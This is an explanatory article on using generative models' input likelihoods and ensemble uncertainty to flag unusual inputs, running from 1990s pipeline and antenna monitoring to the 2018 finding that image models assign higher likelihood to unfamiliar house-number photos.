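# Using generative models to measure uncertainty and flag unusual inputs before a decision

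## What a probability model of the inputs adds to a prediction

A generative model estimates the probability distribution of data, either the inputs x that a system receives or the outputs that may follow from them. Most people know these models for generating images and text, which they do by drawing new samples from the distribution. The distribution can also be used to estimate how probable a new input is, or to give a spread of predictions where an ordinary model gives only one. A person or a program can check this information before acting. Researchers have tried this on oil pipelines, bacterial DNA, medical scans, weather forecasts and particle collisions, with results that range from very good to worse than guessing.

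An ordinary classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. It does not learn p(x), the probability of the input itself. Suppose a classifier is trained to separate orange points from blue points on a plane, and it learns a boundary between the two clouds. If a new point lies far from both clouds but deep on the blue side of the boundary, the classifier gives blue a probability close to one, because it uses only the point's position relative to the boundary. A model of p(x) gives the same point a very low value because no training point was near it. The joint probability of point and label, p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), is therefore low for both colours.

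A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the orange points follow a bell curve around −2 and the blue points one around +2, both with standard deviation 1 and equally common. At x = 2, in the middle of the blue points, the probability of blue is 99.97%. At x = 10, the probability of orange is only about 4 in a billion billion, so the classifier is far more certain about this stray point than about the most typical blue one. Between x = 2 and x = 10, p(x) falls by a factor of about 80 trillion, but the classifier's output doesn't reflect this drop.

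This example makes the method look better than it is, because it has only one dimension and both curves are known. With photographs, the model has to learn p(x) from examples. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that such a model can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than its own training data, which is known as the likelihood paradox.

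### Density, log-likelihood and bits per dimension

For continuous inputs, p(x) is a density, or probability per unit of volume. Only its integral over a region is a probability, so the density itself can exceed 1. For example, a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1 peaks at about 4. Densities also depend on units. Rescaling pixel brightness from 0–1 to 0–255 divides an image's density by 255 for each brightness value in it, though the image is the same. Densities are therefore mostly useful for comparing inputs measured on the same scale.

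Since the densities of images are products of thousands of factors, people work with the logarithm, the log-likelihood. To compare images of different sizes they turn it into bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D,

where D is the number of values in the input. Lower means more likely. CIFAR-10, a much-used set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D = 3,072. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) gives the figure a concrete reading: it is the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. A model that treats all 256 brightness levels as equally likely needs 8. The division by D hides how large the differences are. One bit per dimension on a CIFAR-10 image is a factor of 2³⁰⁷² in probability, or roughly 10⁹²⁵.

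Pixel values in digital images are whole numbers, so a continuous model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood, even on test images, by putting ever narrower spikes of density on those numbers. The usual fix is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) show that this works because the average log-density of the noisy images can never exceed the log-probability that the model implies for the original ones, so spikes can't raise the likelihood without limit.

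### How the models learn, and what likelihood they give

Training usually looks for the parameters that give the training data the highest average log-likelihood. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that this is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution to the model, which is the average of log p_data(x) − log p_model(x) over real data. This divergence is infinite if the model gives zero density to something that does occur. Spreading density over places where no data lie increases it only indirectly, because total probability must equal one and less density is left for the real data. When Theis and colleagues fitted one bell curve to data drawn from several, the fit covered all the data and a good deal of empty space. This is a drawback for a detector, which relies on the density in places where training had no examples.

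Making the probabilities add up to one is also difficult in practice, because a program would have to sum over every possible image, and there are too many. Each family of models avoids this sum in a different way.

An autoregressive model predicts the values of an input one at a time, each from those before it, and multiplies their probabilities: p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) p(x₃|x₁, x₂) ⋯. Each factor is a distribution over, for example, 256 brightness levels, which is easy to make sum to one. If three successive pixels get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, together they have probability 1/16, which corresponds to 4 bits, or 1.33 bits per dimension. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the correct next value. The likelihood is exact, and for whole-number data it is a true probability.

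A normalizing flow maps data to simple noise by an invertible function f. Its density follows from the change-of-variables formula,

p(x) = p₀(f(x)) · |det(∂f/∂x)|,

where p₀ is the density of the noise, usually a standard bell curve in every dimension. The determinant measures how much f stretches or shrinks a small volume around x. In one dimension, f(x) = (x − 5)/2 turns a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 2 into the standard one, and the factor 1/2 corrects for the squeeze. With constants left out, the training loss is ½‖f(x)‖² − log|det(∂f/∂x)|. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, read it term by term: the first part pulls training inputs towards the centre of the noise, and the second stops f from collapsing them all onto one spot. The determinant of a large matrix is expensive, so designers restrict f. A common building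 block copies half of the values unchanged and feeds them to a network that scales and shifts the other half, and the log-determinant is then just the sum of the log-scales. Flows give exact likelihoods as well.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that each input arises from a shorter list of hidden numbers z. A decoder network turns z into a distribution over inputs, and p(x) is the average of p(x|z) over all z, which is again too much to compute. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z|x) over the hidden numbers that could have produced x, and training maximizes

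E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of x, and the second penalizes proposals that stray from the fixed starting distribution p(z). The result is a lower bound on log p(x). The gap between the two depends on how well the encoder does on that particular x, and it may well be larger for unfamiliar inputs because the encoder was not trained on them.

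A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes random noise into an input and adjusts a network until it predicts that noise with a small squared error. With the right weight on each noise level, this loss gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, though the loss in common use is a reweighted approximation, as *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) points out. There is a way to get closer. The network also defines a smooth, deterministic path from any input x₀ to pure noise x_T, along which one can add up the local expansion of volume:

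log p(x₀) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ ∇·v dt,

where v is the velocity along the path and ∇·v the rate of expansion. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the outcome an exact log-likelihood, and for the ideal equation it is. A computer, however, follows the path in finite steps and usually estimates the expansion from random probes, so the number it returns is an estimate. *StAD* (2026) compares two estimators on the same models and finds average gaps of about 0.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on ImageNet photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. The smaller gap still amounts to a factor of about 2⁶¹ per image. That does less harm than it might seem if the aim is to rank inputs, because on ImageNet the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.98.

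The next table compares the model families using figures that Zhai and colleagues collected for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. Their own flow, TarFlow, was the first model to score below 3 bits per dimension.

| Family | Likelihood of a given input | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Exact | 3.83 (PixelCNN), 3.44 (Sparse Transformer) |
| Normalizing flow | Exact | 3.81 (Glow), 2.99 (TarFlow) |
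| Variational autoencoder | Lower bound | 3.52 (Very Deep VAE) |
| Diffusion | Lower bound or estimate | 3.54 (Improved DDPM), 3.40 (VDM) |

Generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a second network trained to distinguish its outputs from real data, are not included here because they provide no practical way to compute an input's likelihood.

Good samples are not evidence that a model has learned a good density. A lookup table of training images produces perfect pictures but has a very low likelihood on new ones. A model can also have a good density and produce bad samples. Theis and colleagues describe a mixture that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. Nearly all of its samples are noise, yet its log-likelihood on any image is at most log 100 below that of the excellent model, or 0.002 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

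### An unusual input and an uncertain prediction

How unusual an input is and how uncertain its prediction is are separate questions. A scrawled digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 may be ordinary for a post office, yet the prediction is about 50/50. The stray blue point was the opposite case, an unusual input with a near-certain prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to practice. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can label an aeroplane with high confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs, because its training didn't require it to learn what sets both apart from aeroplanes.

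Uncertainty about the prediction has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, as with the ambiguous digit, and more examples of the same sort will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data can reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the distinction is a modelling convention. The same variation can count as either, depending on the class of models and what information the inputs contain.

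The standard way to separate them uses an ensemble, several models that differ, for instance, in their random starting points. The measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of the members' entropies + mutual information.

The average entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information between the label and the choice of model, which is simply what remains, stands for epistemic uncertainty. With two models and two classes, cat and dog, the sums look like this, in bits:

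| Probability of "cat" from the two models | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The first two rows show why splitting the uncertainty is useful. The average prediction is 50–50 in both, but in the first each model predicts about 50–50 because the picture is ambiguous, while in the second the models strongly favour different answers. The third row shows a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg discuss. The models favour different answers, but only mildly, so the epistemic part is close to zero. The last row could describe the aeroplane, since both models extrapolate in the same direction and every uncertainty in that row is close to zero.

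When the prediction is a quantity, variance replaces entropy. If one model forecasts 10 degrees and another 14, each with a variance of 1, the aleatoric part is the average variance, 1, and the epistemic part is the variance of the two means, 4, for a total of 5.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that no refinement of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can replace a model of the inputs. One reason is that disagreement among M equally weighted models can add at most log M to the entropy, however strange the input. That limit is 1 bit for two models and 2.3 bits for five. They also trained five classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 images, and the house numbers' epistemic uncertainty was not systematically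 higher. The researchers ranked the images by each measure, discarded the most suspicious first and measured accuracy on the rest. Epistemic uncertainty gave the worst ranking. Aleatoric uncertainty did better, and p(y|x) multiplied by the true p(x) did much better than either.

The true p(x) is known only in such an experiment, so the last result shows how much a perfect model of the inputs would help but leaves open how much of that benefit a learned model can provide. Aldomà and colleagues concede that learning p(x) for images remains very hard, and that a low joint probability does not reveal whether the input or the prediction caused it. The second limitation is a good reason to report the two numbers separately.

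### Rare inputs, changed conditions and new classes

Researchers call an input in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. An input with low density could be either. For the classifier of cats and dogs, a hairless cat is rare but in-distribution, because such cats occasionally appear among ordinary cats. The prediction may well be right, though few training examples support it.

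If the owner replaces the camera with an infrared one, the pictures change but the correct labels stay the same. This is a covariate shift. Li and colleagues give other examples, such as images from different machines and hospitals, and speech with different accents. A warning on every input is of little use after the first day, and the owner needs a classifier that can handle the new pictures.

The aeroplane belongs to a class that was absent from training, which is called a semantic shift. Any answer the classifier gives will be wrong, so the only useful responses are to abstain or to refer the picture to a person. Some new classes are harder to notice than others. A wolf is "near" OOD because it looks much like a dog, while an aeroplane is "far" OOD. A single score may flag the hairless cat, the infrared picture and the aeroplane alike, so someone has to look at the context to find the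 cause. For example, if all scores jump on the day the camera is changed, the camera is the likely cause.

### Measuring a detector

We can define the usual measures with a small set of made-up scores, where a higher score means a more suspicious input, as with bits per dimension. Twenty in-distribution inputs have the whole numbers from 1 to 20 as their scores, and five OOD inputs have scores of 12.5, 18.5, 19.5, 22 and 25.

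AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. The OOD input scores higher in 12 + 18 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 89 of the 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass unflagged at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Here that threshold accepts scores up to 19 and two of the five OOD inputs pass, so FPR95 is 40%, which shows that a detector with a fairly high AUROC can still miss a large share of OOD inputs.

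Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the classifier states 90% confidence on all 25 inputs. It gets 18 of the 20 in-distribution inputs right and all five OOD inputs wrong, since those belong to a new class. It is perfectly calibrated on the in-distribution data, but on the full set its accuracy is 72%, 18 points below its stated confidence. The expected calibration error, the most common summary of calibration, groups predictions by stated confidence and averages these gaps across the groups. Gillis and Trappenberg note that it is sensitive to how the groups are drawn. They also note that a model corrected using in-distribution data can still be confidently wrong after a shift, as the classifier is on the five OOD inputs.

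Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system acts instead of abstaining or referring. Suppose the two in-distribution inputs that the classifier gets wrong have scores of 17 and 20. If the system acts on every input, coverage is 100% and accuracy is 72%. If it acts only on inputs with scores up to 19, coverage falls to 84% and accuracy rises to 86%. With a threshold of 12, coverage is 48% and the system makes no mistakes. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage for all such thresholds. The best threshold depends on how harmful mistakes are, how burdensome referrals are, and how common OOD inputs actually are.

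## Oil pipeline monitoring, 1994: refusing inputs of low density

Offshore wells produce a mixture of oil, water and gas. Separating the three at sea is expensive, so some operators send the mixture ashore through one pipe, as *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) explains. They still need to know how much of the flow is oil, to manage the reservoir and to agree on the amount when the oil changes owners.

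Gamma rays can measure the amounts of oil, water and gas in a pipe without anyone opening it. Each substance weakens a beam by a different amount, which depends on the energy of the rays, so readings at two energies can in principle show how much of the beam's path lies in each substance. The volumes also depend on how the substances are arranged. Suppose a pipe contains only oil and gas, and half of a vertical beam through its centre passes through oil. If the oil lies in a flat layer at the bottom, it fills half of the pipe. If it forms a ring along the wall around a core of gas, the core has half the pipe's diameter and a quarter of its cross-section, so the oil fills three quarters of the pipe.

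Several beams together give information about the arrangement, but real flows take many forms and are hard to model from physics. Bishop and James therefore trained neural networks to work out both the arrangement and the fractions from the readings, and reported high accuracy in *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* (1993). *EM Optimization of Latent-Variable Density Models*, by Bishop, Svensen and Williams, describes a simulated data set for the same problem. Each example has 12 readings, with realistic noise, from a pipe in which the three substances form layers, nested rings or an even mixture. *Archive of the 3 Phase Oil Data* lists 1,000 examples each for training, validation and testing, all with arrangements and fractions drawn from the same uniform distributions.

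A good result on such a test set is little evidence of how the network will handle a flow that takes a fourth form. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) wrote that one of the key factors limiting neural networks in industry was the difficulty of showing that a network would stay reliable in routine use. He named novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of errors.

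Certifiers had the same problem. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, worked with Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, and found no established method for validating neural networks in safety-critical systems. Inspectors normally check software against a specification, but a network has no rigorous one because it learns its function from examples. Lloyd's Register could be liable if a system failed under conditions for which the company had certified it. Nabney, Paven and colleagues (1997), in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, tried assessment guidelines on two applications and concluded that inspectors could assess networks as statistical models.

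### Novelty and prediction error

Bishop proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and used the pipeline problem to study how it relates to the reliability of the network's output. There is a mathematical reason to expect a link if we measure novelty by the density p(x) of the training inputs. Let y(x) be the network's estimate of the oil fraction and t the true fraction. The average squared error, which training tries to make small, splits into two parts:

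average error = ∫ (y(x) − E[t|x])² p(x) dx + ∫ Var(t|x) p(x) dx.

The first part measures the difference between the network's answer and the best possible answer to each input, weighted by p(x). A large mistake where p(x) is close to zero adds almost nothing to the total, so training does little to correct it. The second part, aleatoric uncertainty, can be large even where p(x) is high, for instance if the same readings often occur with different oil fractions, so a high density doesn't guarantee a small error.

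A simple way to estimate p(x) is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every training input and averages the curves. With training inputs at 1, 2 and 4 and curves of standard deviation 0.5, the estimate is 0.32 at x = 1.5 and about 0.000000004 at x = 7. Very narrow curves make almost every new input look novel, while very wide curves fill the gaps between groups of training inputs.

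Checking the density of an input is much stricter than checking the range of each reading. For a given arrangement of oil, water and gas in the pipe, only the fractions of oil and water can vary freely, since gas makes up the rest. Apart from noise, the 12 readings then lie on a two-dimensional sheet, so most of the 12-dimensional space is empty. A faulty detector might give a reading that is normal in itself but doesn't fit the other 11. A range check would accept this input, but a good density model would give it a very low density.

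### What a density threshold assumes

Suppose that a share α of future inputs is novel, with density q(x), and that the rest follow the training density p(x). By Bayes' rule,

P(novel | x) = αq(x) / (αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · p(x)/q(x)).

The probability that x is novel thus depends on the ratio q(x)/p(x), and a low p(x) alone does not make x likely to be novel. A system that refuses inputs more likely to be novel than not refuses x when p(x) < αq(x)/(1 − α). This becomes a fixed threshold on p(x) if q is uniform, meaning that novel inputs are equally likely everywhere in some region.

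For example, let p, the density of ordinary inputs, be a standard bell curve, N(0,1), and let novel inputs be uniform between −10 and 10, so their density q is 0.05. If 1% of inputs are novel, the system should refuse those beyond ±3.65. If 10% are novel, the limit moves in to ±2.92. If 1% are novel but spread from −100 to 100, the limit moves out to ±4.24, because fewer of them land close to the ordinary inputs. Anyone who picks a density threshold by hand is implicitly guessing how common novel inputs are and how widely they spread.

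Järve, Haavel and Kull credit Bishop with the result that a uniform q reduces the Bayes decision to a density threshold. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they prove the stronger result that if q is uniform, p(x) is also the best possible score for ranking inputs. Their proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that a threshold on q(x)/p(x) catches as many novel inputs as possible for any given rate of false alarms. When q is constant, ranking by this ratio is the same as ranking by low p(x), so no other score can have a higher AUROC. They then tested density scores on encoded images.

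A uniform q guarantees this result, but any q works if the ratio rises whenever p(x) falls. For example, if novel inputs follow N(0,9), a wider bell curve around the same centre, the ratio is (1/3)e^(4x²/9). This grows with distance from the centre, so low density is again the best score.

### When novel inputs gather in one place

The density threshold does worse when novel inputs lie mostly to one side. If p = N(0,1) again and the novel inputs follow q = N(2,1), the ratio p(x)/q(x) is e^(2−2x).

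| x | p(x) | q(x) | p(x)/q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 | 2,981 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.054 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.24 | 0.018 |

The inputs −3 and 3 have the same density under p, the distribution of ordinary inputs, so a density threshold must treat them alike. But −3 is about 3,000 times more likely under p than under q, the distribution of novel inputs, while 3 is about 55 times more likely under q. A threshold that refuses −3 may accept 2, which is far more typical of novel inputs. Ranking inputs by low density gives an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the correct ratio, p/q. When each test refuses 5% of ordinary inputs, the density threshold refuses 52% of novel inputs and a threshold on the ratio refuses 64%.

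Refusing −3 can still be reasonable for an operator who wants to avoid unsupported predictions, because few training examples support a prediction there. An operator looking for a particular kind of fault, however, should not count −3 as evidence of that fault. Bishop was concerned with the reliability of the output, and the density of the training data is relevant to that whatever q is.

Whether q is uniform also depends on how we write down the inputs. Suppose a reading x is always positive and has density e^(−x). The density is 0.90 at x = 0.1 and 0.37 at x = 1, so x = 1 looks more novel. If an engineer records the logarithm of the same reading instead, the change-of-variables formula multiplies each density by x. The values become 0.09 and 0.37, so x = 0.1 now looks more novel. The ratio q(x)/p(x) does not change, because the factor x multiplies both densities. Järve and colleagues hypothesize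 that some transformation can always make q uniform, but finding it would require knowing something about q.

Routine use can provide some of that knowledge. The unlabelled inputs that arrive in practice have the density m(x) = (1 − α)p(x) + αq(x). Dividing by p(x) gives 1 − α + αq(x)/p(x), which rises with q(x)/p(x). An analyst who estimates both m and p can therefore rank inputs correctly without knowing q or α. This method can't help with the first novel input, because it needs enough of them to change m noticeably.

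### An explicit "unknown" state for antenna faults

Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, chose q explicitly instead of picking a threshold. He was monitoring the motors and sensors that point the large antennas NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to communicate with spacecraft. Thousands of faults are possible. Each is very unlikely, but over time some will probably occur, and engineers can't collect training data for them all. A classifier trained on the common faults has to assign every other fault to one of the classes it was trained on.

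Smyth kept the classifier and added a density model and an extra state, "unknown". The system computes P(unknown | x) by the formula above, with α as the prior probability of the unknown state, then multiplies the classifier's probability for each known state by 1 − P(unknown | x). For example, suppose q = 0.05, α = 2%, and the classifier assigns a 90% probability to a failed tachometer, a sensor that measures speed. If p(x) = 0.3, the probability of "unknown" is only 0.3%, so the probability of a failed tachometer stays at about 90%. At p(x) = 0.001, the probability of "unknown" rises to 51%, which reduces the probability of a failed tachometer to 45%.

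The system recorded sensor data 50 times a second and summarized every four seconds of data in 12 numbers. The classifier used all 12 to distinguish normal operation from three common faults. The density model, a mixture of ten bell curves, used only the two that Smyth judged most sensitive to changes in the system, because density models need far more data as the number of inputs grows. For q, the density of data of unknown origin, he used a flat density over a bounded range. Narrower bounds make q larger within them, which makes novelty easier to detect. He called the choice of q "basically ill-posed", but noted that picking a threshold directly is also problematic.

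Because faults last for some time, Smyth also combined the evidence from successive four-second windows. He used a hidden Markov model, in which the system stays in its current state or switches with fixed probabilities. He assumed that unknown faults last ten seconds on average, or 2.5 windows, which gives a 60% chance of staying in that state from one window to the next. For known faults he assumed an hour, which gives a 99.9% chance.

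Smyth tested the system for an hour on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, and introduced two known faults for 15 minutes each. The classifier alone produced noisy estimates with many potential false alarms. The full system was much steadier, but Smyth attributed this to the Markov model, so it is not evidence for the density model. Better evidence came between the eighth and tenth minutes, when the full system reported an unknown state that nobody had planned. Smyth later found large disturbances of unknown origin in the raw sensor data. Without the density model, the classifier also detected a problem then, but reported it as one of the known faults.

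In further tests, Smyth left known faults out of the classifier's training and then presented them to the system, which reported "unknown" every time. He gave no false alarm rate, so it is hard to say how often operators would have had to investigate a normal antenna. A density model alone detected unknown states about as well as the density model and classifier together, but it was significantly worse at telling known states apart, which is a good argument for using both. Smyth also planned to have the system save unusual data for engineers to study, so a detection would be useful even if nobody could identify the fault at the time.

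### Detecting seizures from normal recordings

In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) wanted to use as few hand-picked thresholds as possible. They built a mixture of bell curves from examples of "normal" states only. During training, the model adds a curve when the existing ones do not cover an example well enough. After training, the same threshold is used to detect novelty, so an input is novel if the model would have needed a new curve to represent it.

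They used the method to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording. The model learns only from normal data, so it needs no examples of seizures, which is a great advantage when seizures are rare or vary between patients. The shared threshold removes one arbitrary choice, but it is set without information about how seizures compare with other unusual signals, such as those from a loose sensor.

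## Photographs and house numbers, 2018: higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

Smyth's density model used only two inputs. By 2018, normalizing flows and autoregressive models could handle photographs with thousands of values. Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether Bishop's rule of refusing low-density inputs worked with these models. The rule failed to distinguish animals and vehicles from house numbers, a task people find trivial.

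They trained Glow, a normalizing flow by Kingma and Dhariwal, on CIFAR-10. Then they measured the likelihood of new CIFAR-10 images and of images from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of house-number photographs of the same size. They also trained a Glow on FashionMNIST, which consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The scores are in bits per dimension, so lower means more likely:

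| Training set | Its training images | Its test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than even their own training images. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between the two test sets is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. For the model trained on FashionMNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the gap is about 880 bits per image.

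The CIFAR-10 model was smaller than the original Glow, to fit on one graphics processor, but the original scored only slightly better on CIFAR-10, at 3.35. A Glow trained on SVHN modeled house numbers better than the CIFAR-10 model did, scoring 2.057 on SVHN test images. House numbers seem easier to predict than photographs of animals and vehicles, so even a model trained on other images does fairly well on them.

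Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher likelihood, so the difference in averages was not due to a few extreme images. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) later measured an AUROC of 6.4% for Glow on these two datasets. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) point out that, when a house number is paired with a photograph, the house number therefore has the higher likelihood about 93.6% of the time.

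Reversing the rule to refuse images with a high likelihood would catch most house numbers, but it would accept random noise, on which the original rule had an AUROC of 100% in Morningstar and colleagues' tests. It would also do badly on photographs of celebrities' faces, where the original rule had an AUROC of 91%. Choosing the right rule therefore requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

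### Other models, other images and constant volume

Nalisnick and colleagues repeated both comparisons with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, and found the same reversal. PixelCNN gives true probabilities, so the reversal is not an artefact of using densities. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

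Other pairs of image sets gave similar results. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CelebA images. A Glow trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes) than to ImageNet images. The difference was large for SVHN and modest for the other two.

The effect disappears when the datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, and Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99% for this direction. The MNIST model likewise gave clothing a lower likelihood than digits. A researcher who tested only these two cases would have concluded that the method works very well.

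Nalisnick and colleagues then examined the two terms of a flow's log-likelihood separately. The log-density of the noise was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be for unfamiliar images. But the log-determinant, the term for stretching, was so much higher for SVHN that the total log-likelihood was higher too.

This suggested that the log-determinant might be the cause, especially since training rewards a flow for stretching space and so for being sensitive to small changes in the input. To test this, the researchers built a Glow whose coupling layers only shift values, without scaling them. The remaining layers mix the channels at each pixel with fixed matrices, so they change volume by the same factor for every image. The log-determinant in this constant-volume model therefore can't affect how images rank by likelihood, but SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

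The reversal was also present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. Training five Glows from different random starting points and averaging their likelihoods did not help either. The average of five densities is between a fifth of the largest and the largest itself, so its logarithm is within log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, of the highest log-likelihood among the five models. Averaging could therefore lower a house number's score by thousands of bits only if all five models gave it a low likelihood.

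The most extreme scores came from artificial images. With the CIFAR-10 model, a uniformly grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, better than any of the photographic sets, and random images scored 15.773. Uniform guessing would score 8 on both. The model therefore detects random noise very well, but it assigns the grey image a much higher likelihood than the photographs it was trained on.

### The second-order analysis

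Nalisnick and colleagues wanted to predict which data sets would get a higher likelihood than the training data. The quantity to explain is the difference between two averages,

gap = E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR[log p(x)],

where p is the density that the model learned from CIFAR-10. A positive gap means a reversal.

First, they approximated the log-density around some image x₀ by its value, slope and curvature there:

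log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½(x − x₀)ᵀH(x − x₀).

Here g is the vector of first derivatives of log p at x₀, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Averaging this over each data set and subtracting removes the constant log p(x₀) and leaves

gap ≈ gᵀ(mean_SVHN − mean_CIFAR) + ½ Tr{H(Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)}.

Each Σ is a covariance matrix, with the variance of each pixel value on its diagonal and the covariances between pixel values elsewhere. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two data sets have the same mean and we choose that mean as x₀, the first term is zero. The gap is then half the trace of the product of the curvature and the difference in covariances.

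For the constant-volume Glow, the log-determinant is the same everywhere and has no curvature. All the curvature comes from the noise distribution, a bell curve with variance σ², whose log-density curves downwards. If we also ignore the covariances between different pixel values, the gap becomes

gap ≈ −(1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² (V_SVHN,c − V_CIFAR,c).

The sum runs over the three colour channels. V is the total variance of a channel over its 1,024 pixel positions, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and α_c is a number that depends on the model's weights. The measured variances were:

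| Colour channel | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49.6 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| Second | 52.7 | 59.2 | 6.5 |
| Third | 53.6 | 68.1 | 14.5 |

Inserting them gives

gap ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ².

This gap can't be negative, whatever weights the model has learned, because squares can't be negative. The formula therefore predicts a reversal for every member of an ensemble and at every stage of training. The sign is the same for any noise distribution whose log-density curves downwards everywhere, not just a bell curve.

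Suppose one-dimensional training data follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model fits them perfectly. The model's log-density is −x²/2 plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, the training data have an average log-density of −0.5. Data with mean 0 and variance 0.25 have an average of −0.125 because they stay closer to the peak, so the model gives them a higher average log-likelihood than the data it was trained on.

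Nalisnick and colleagues wrote that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that both sets have roughly the same average image but house numbers vary less around it. This also explains why the effect occurs in only one direction. When a model is trained on SVHN instead, CIFAR-10 images vary more than the training images, so they lie further from the average, where the density is lower. ImageNet has the highest variance and SVHN the lowest, which matches the large gap for SVHN and the modest gaps for the two CIFAR sets under the ImageNet model.

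### What the derivation assumes

The approximation is accurate only close to x₀, and real images are not close to the average image. The variances in the table imply that a CIFAR-10 pixel value typically differs from its mean by about a quarter of the brightness range. Nalisnick and colleagues called the approach crude.

The means of the two sets are also only roughly equal. The largest difference at any pixel position is just under 38 of 256 brightness levels. If the log-density is steep at x₀, even a modest difference in means could add a large positive or negative term.

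The formula applies only to the constant-volume model. The ordinary Glow that produced the score of 2.389 has a log-determinant that varies from image to image, and its curvature could have either sign. The derivation also treats the flow's output as a linear function of the image, although neural networks compute the shifts in the coupling layers. The claim that the sign is the same for any weights depends on this simplification.

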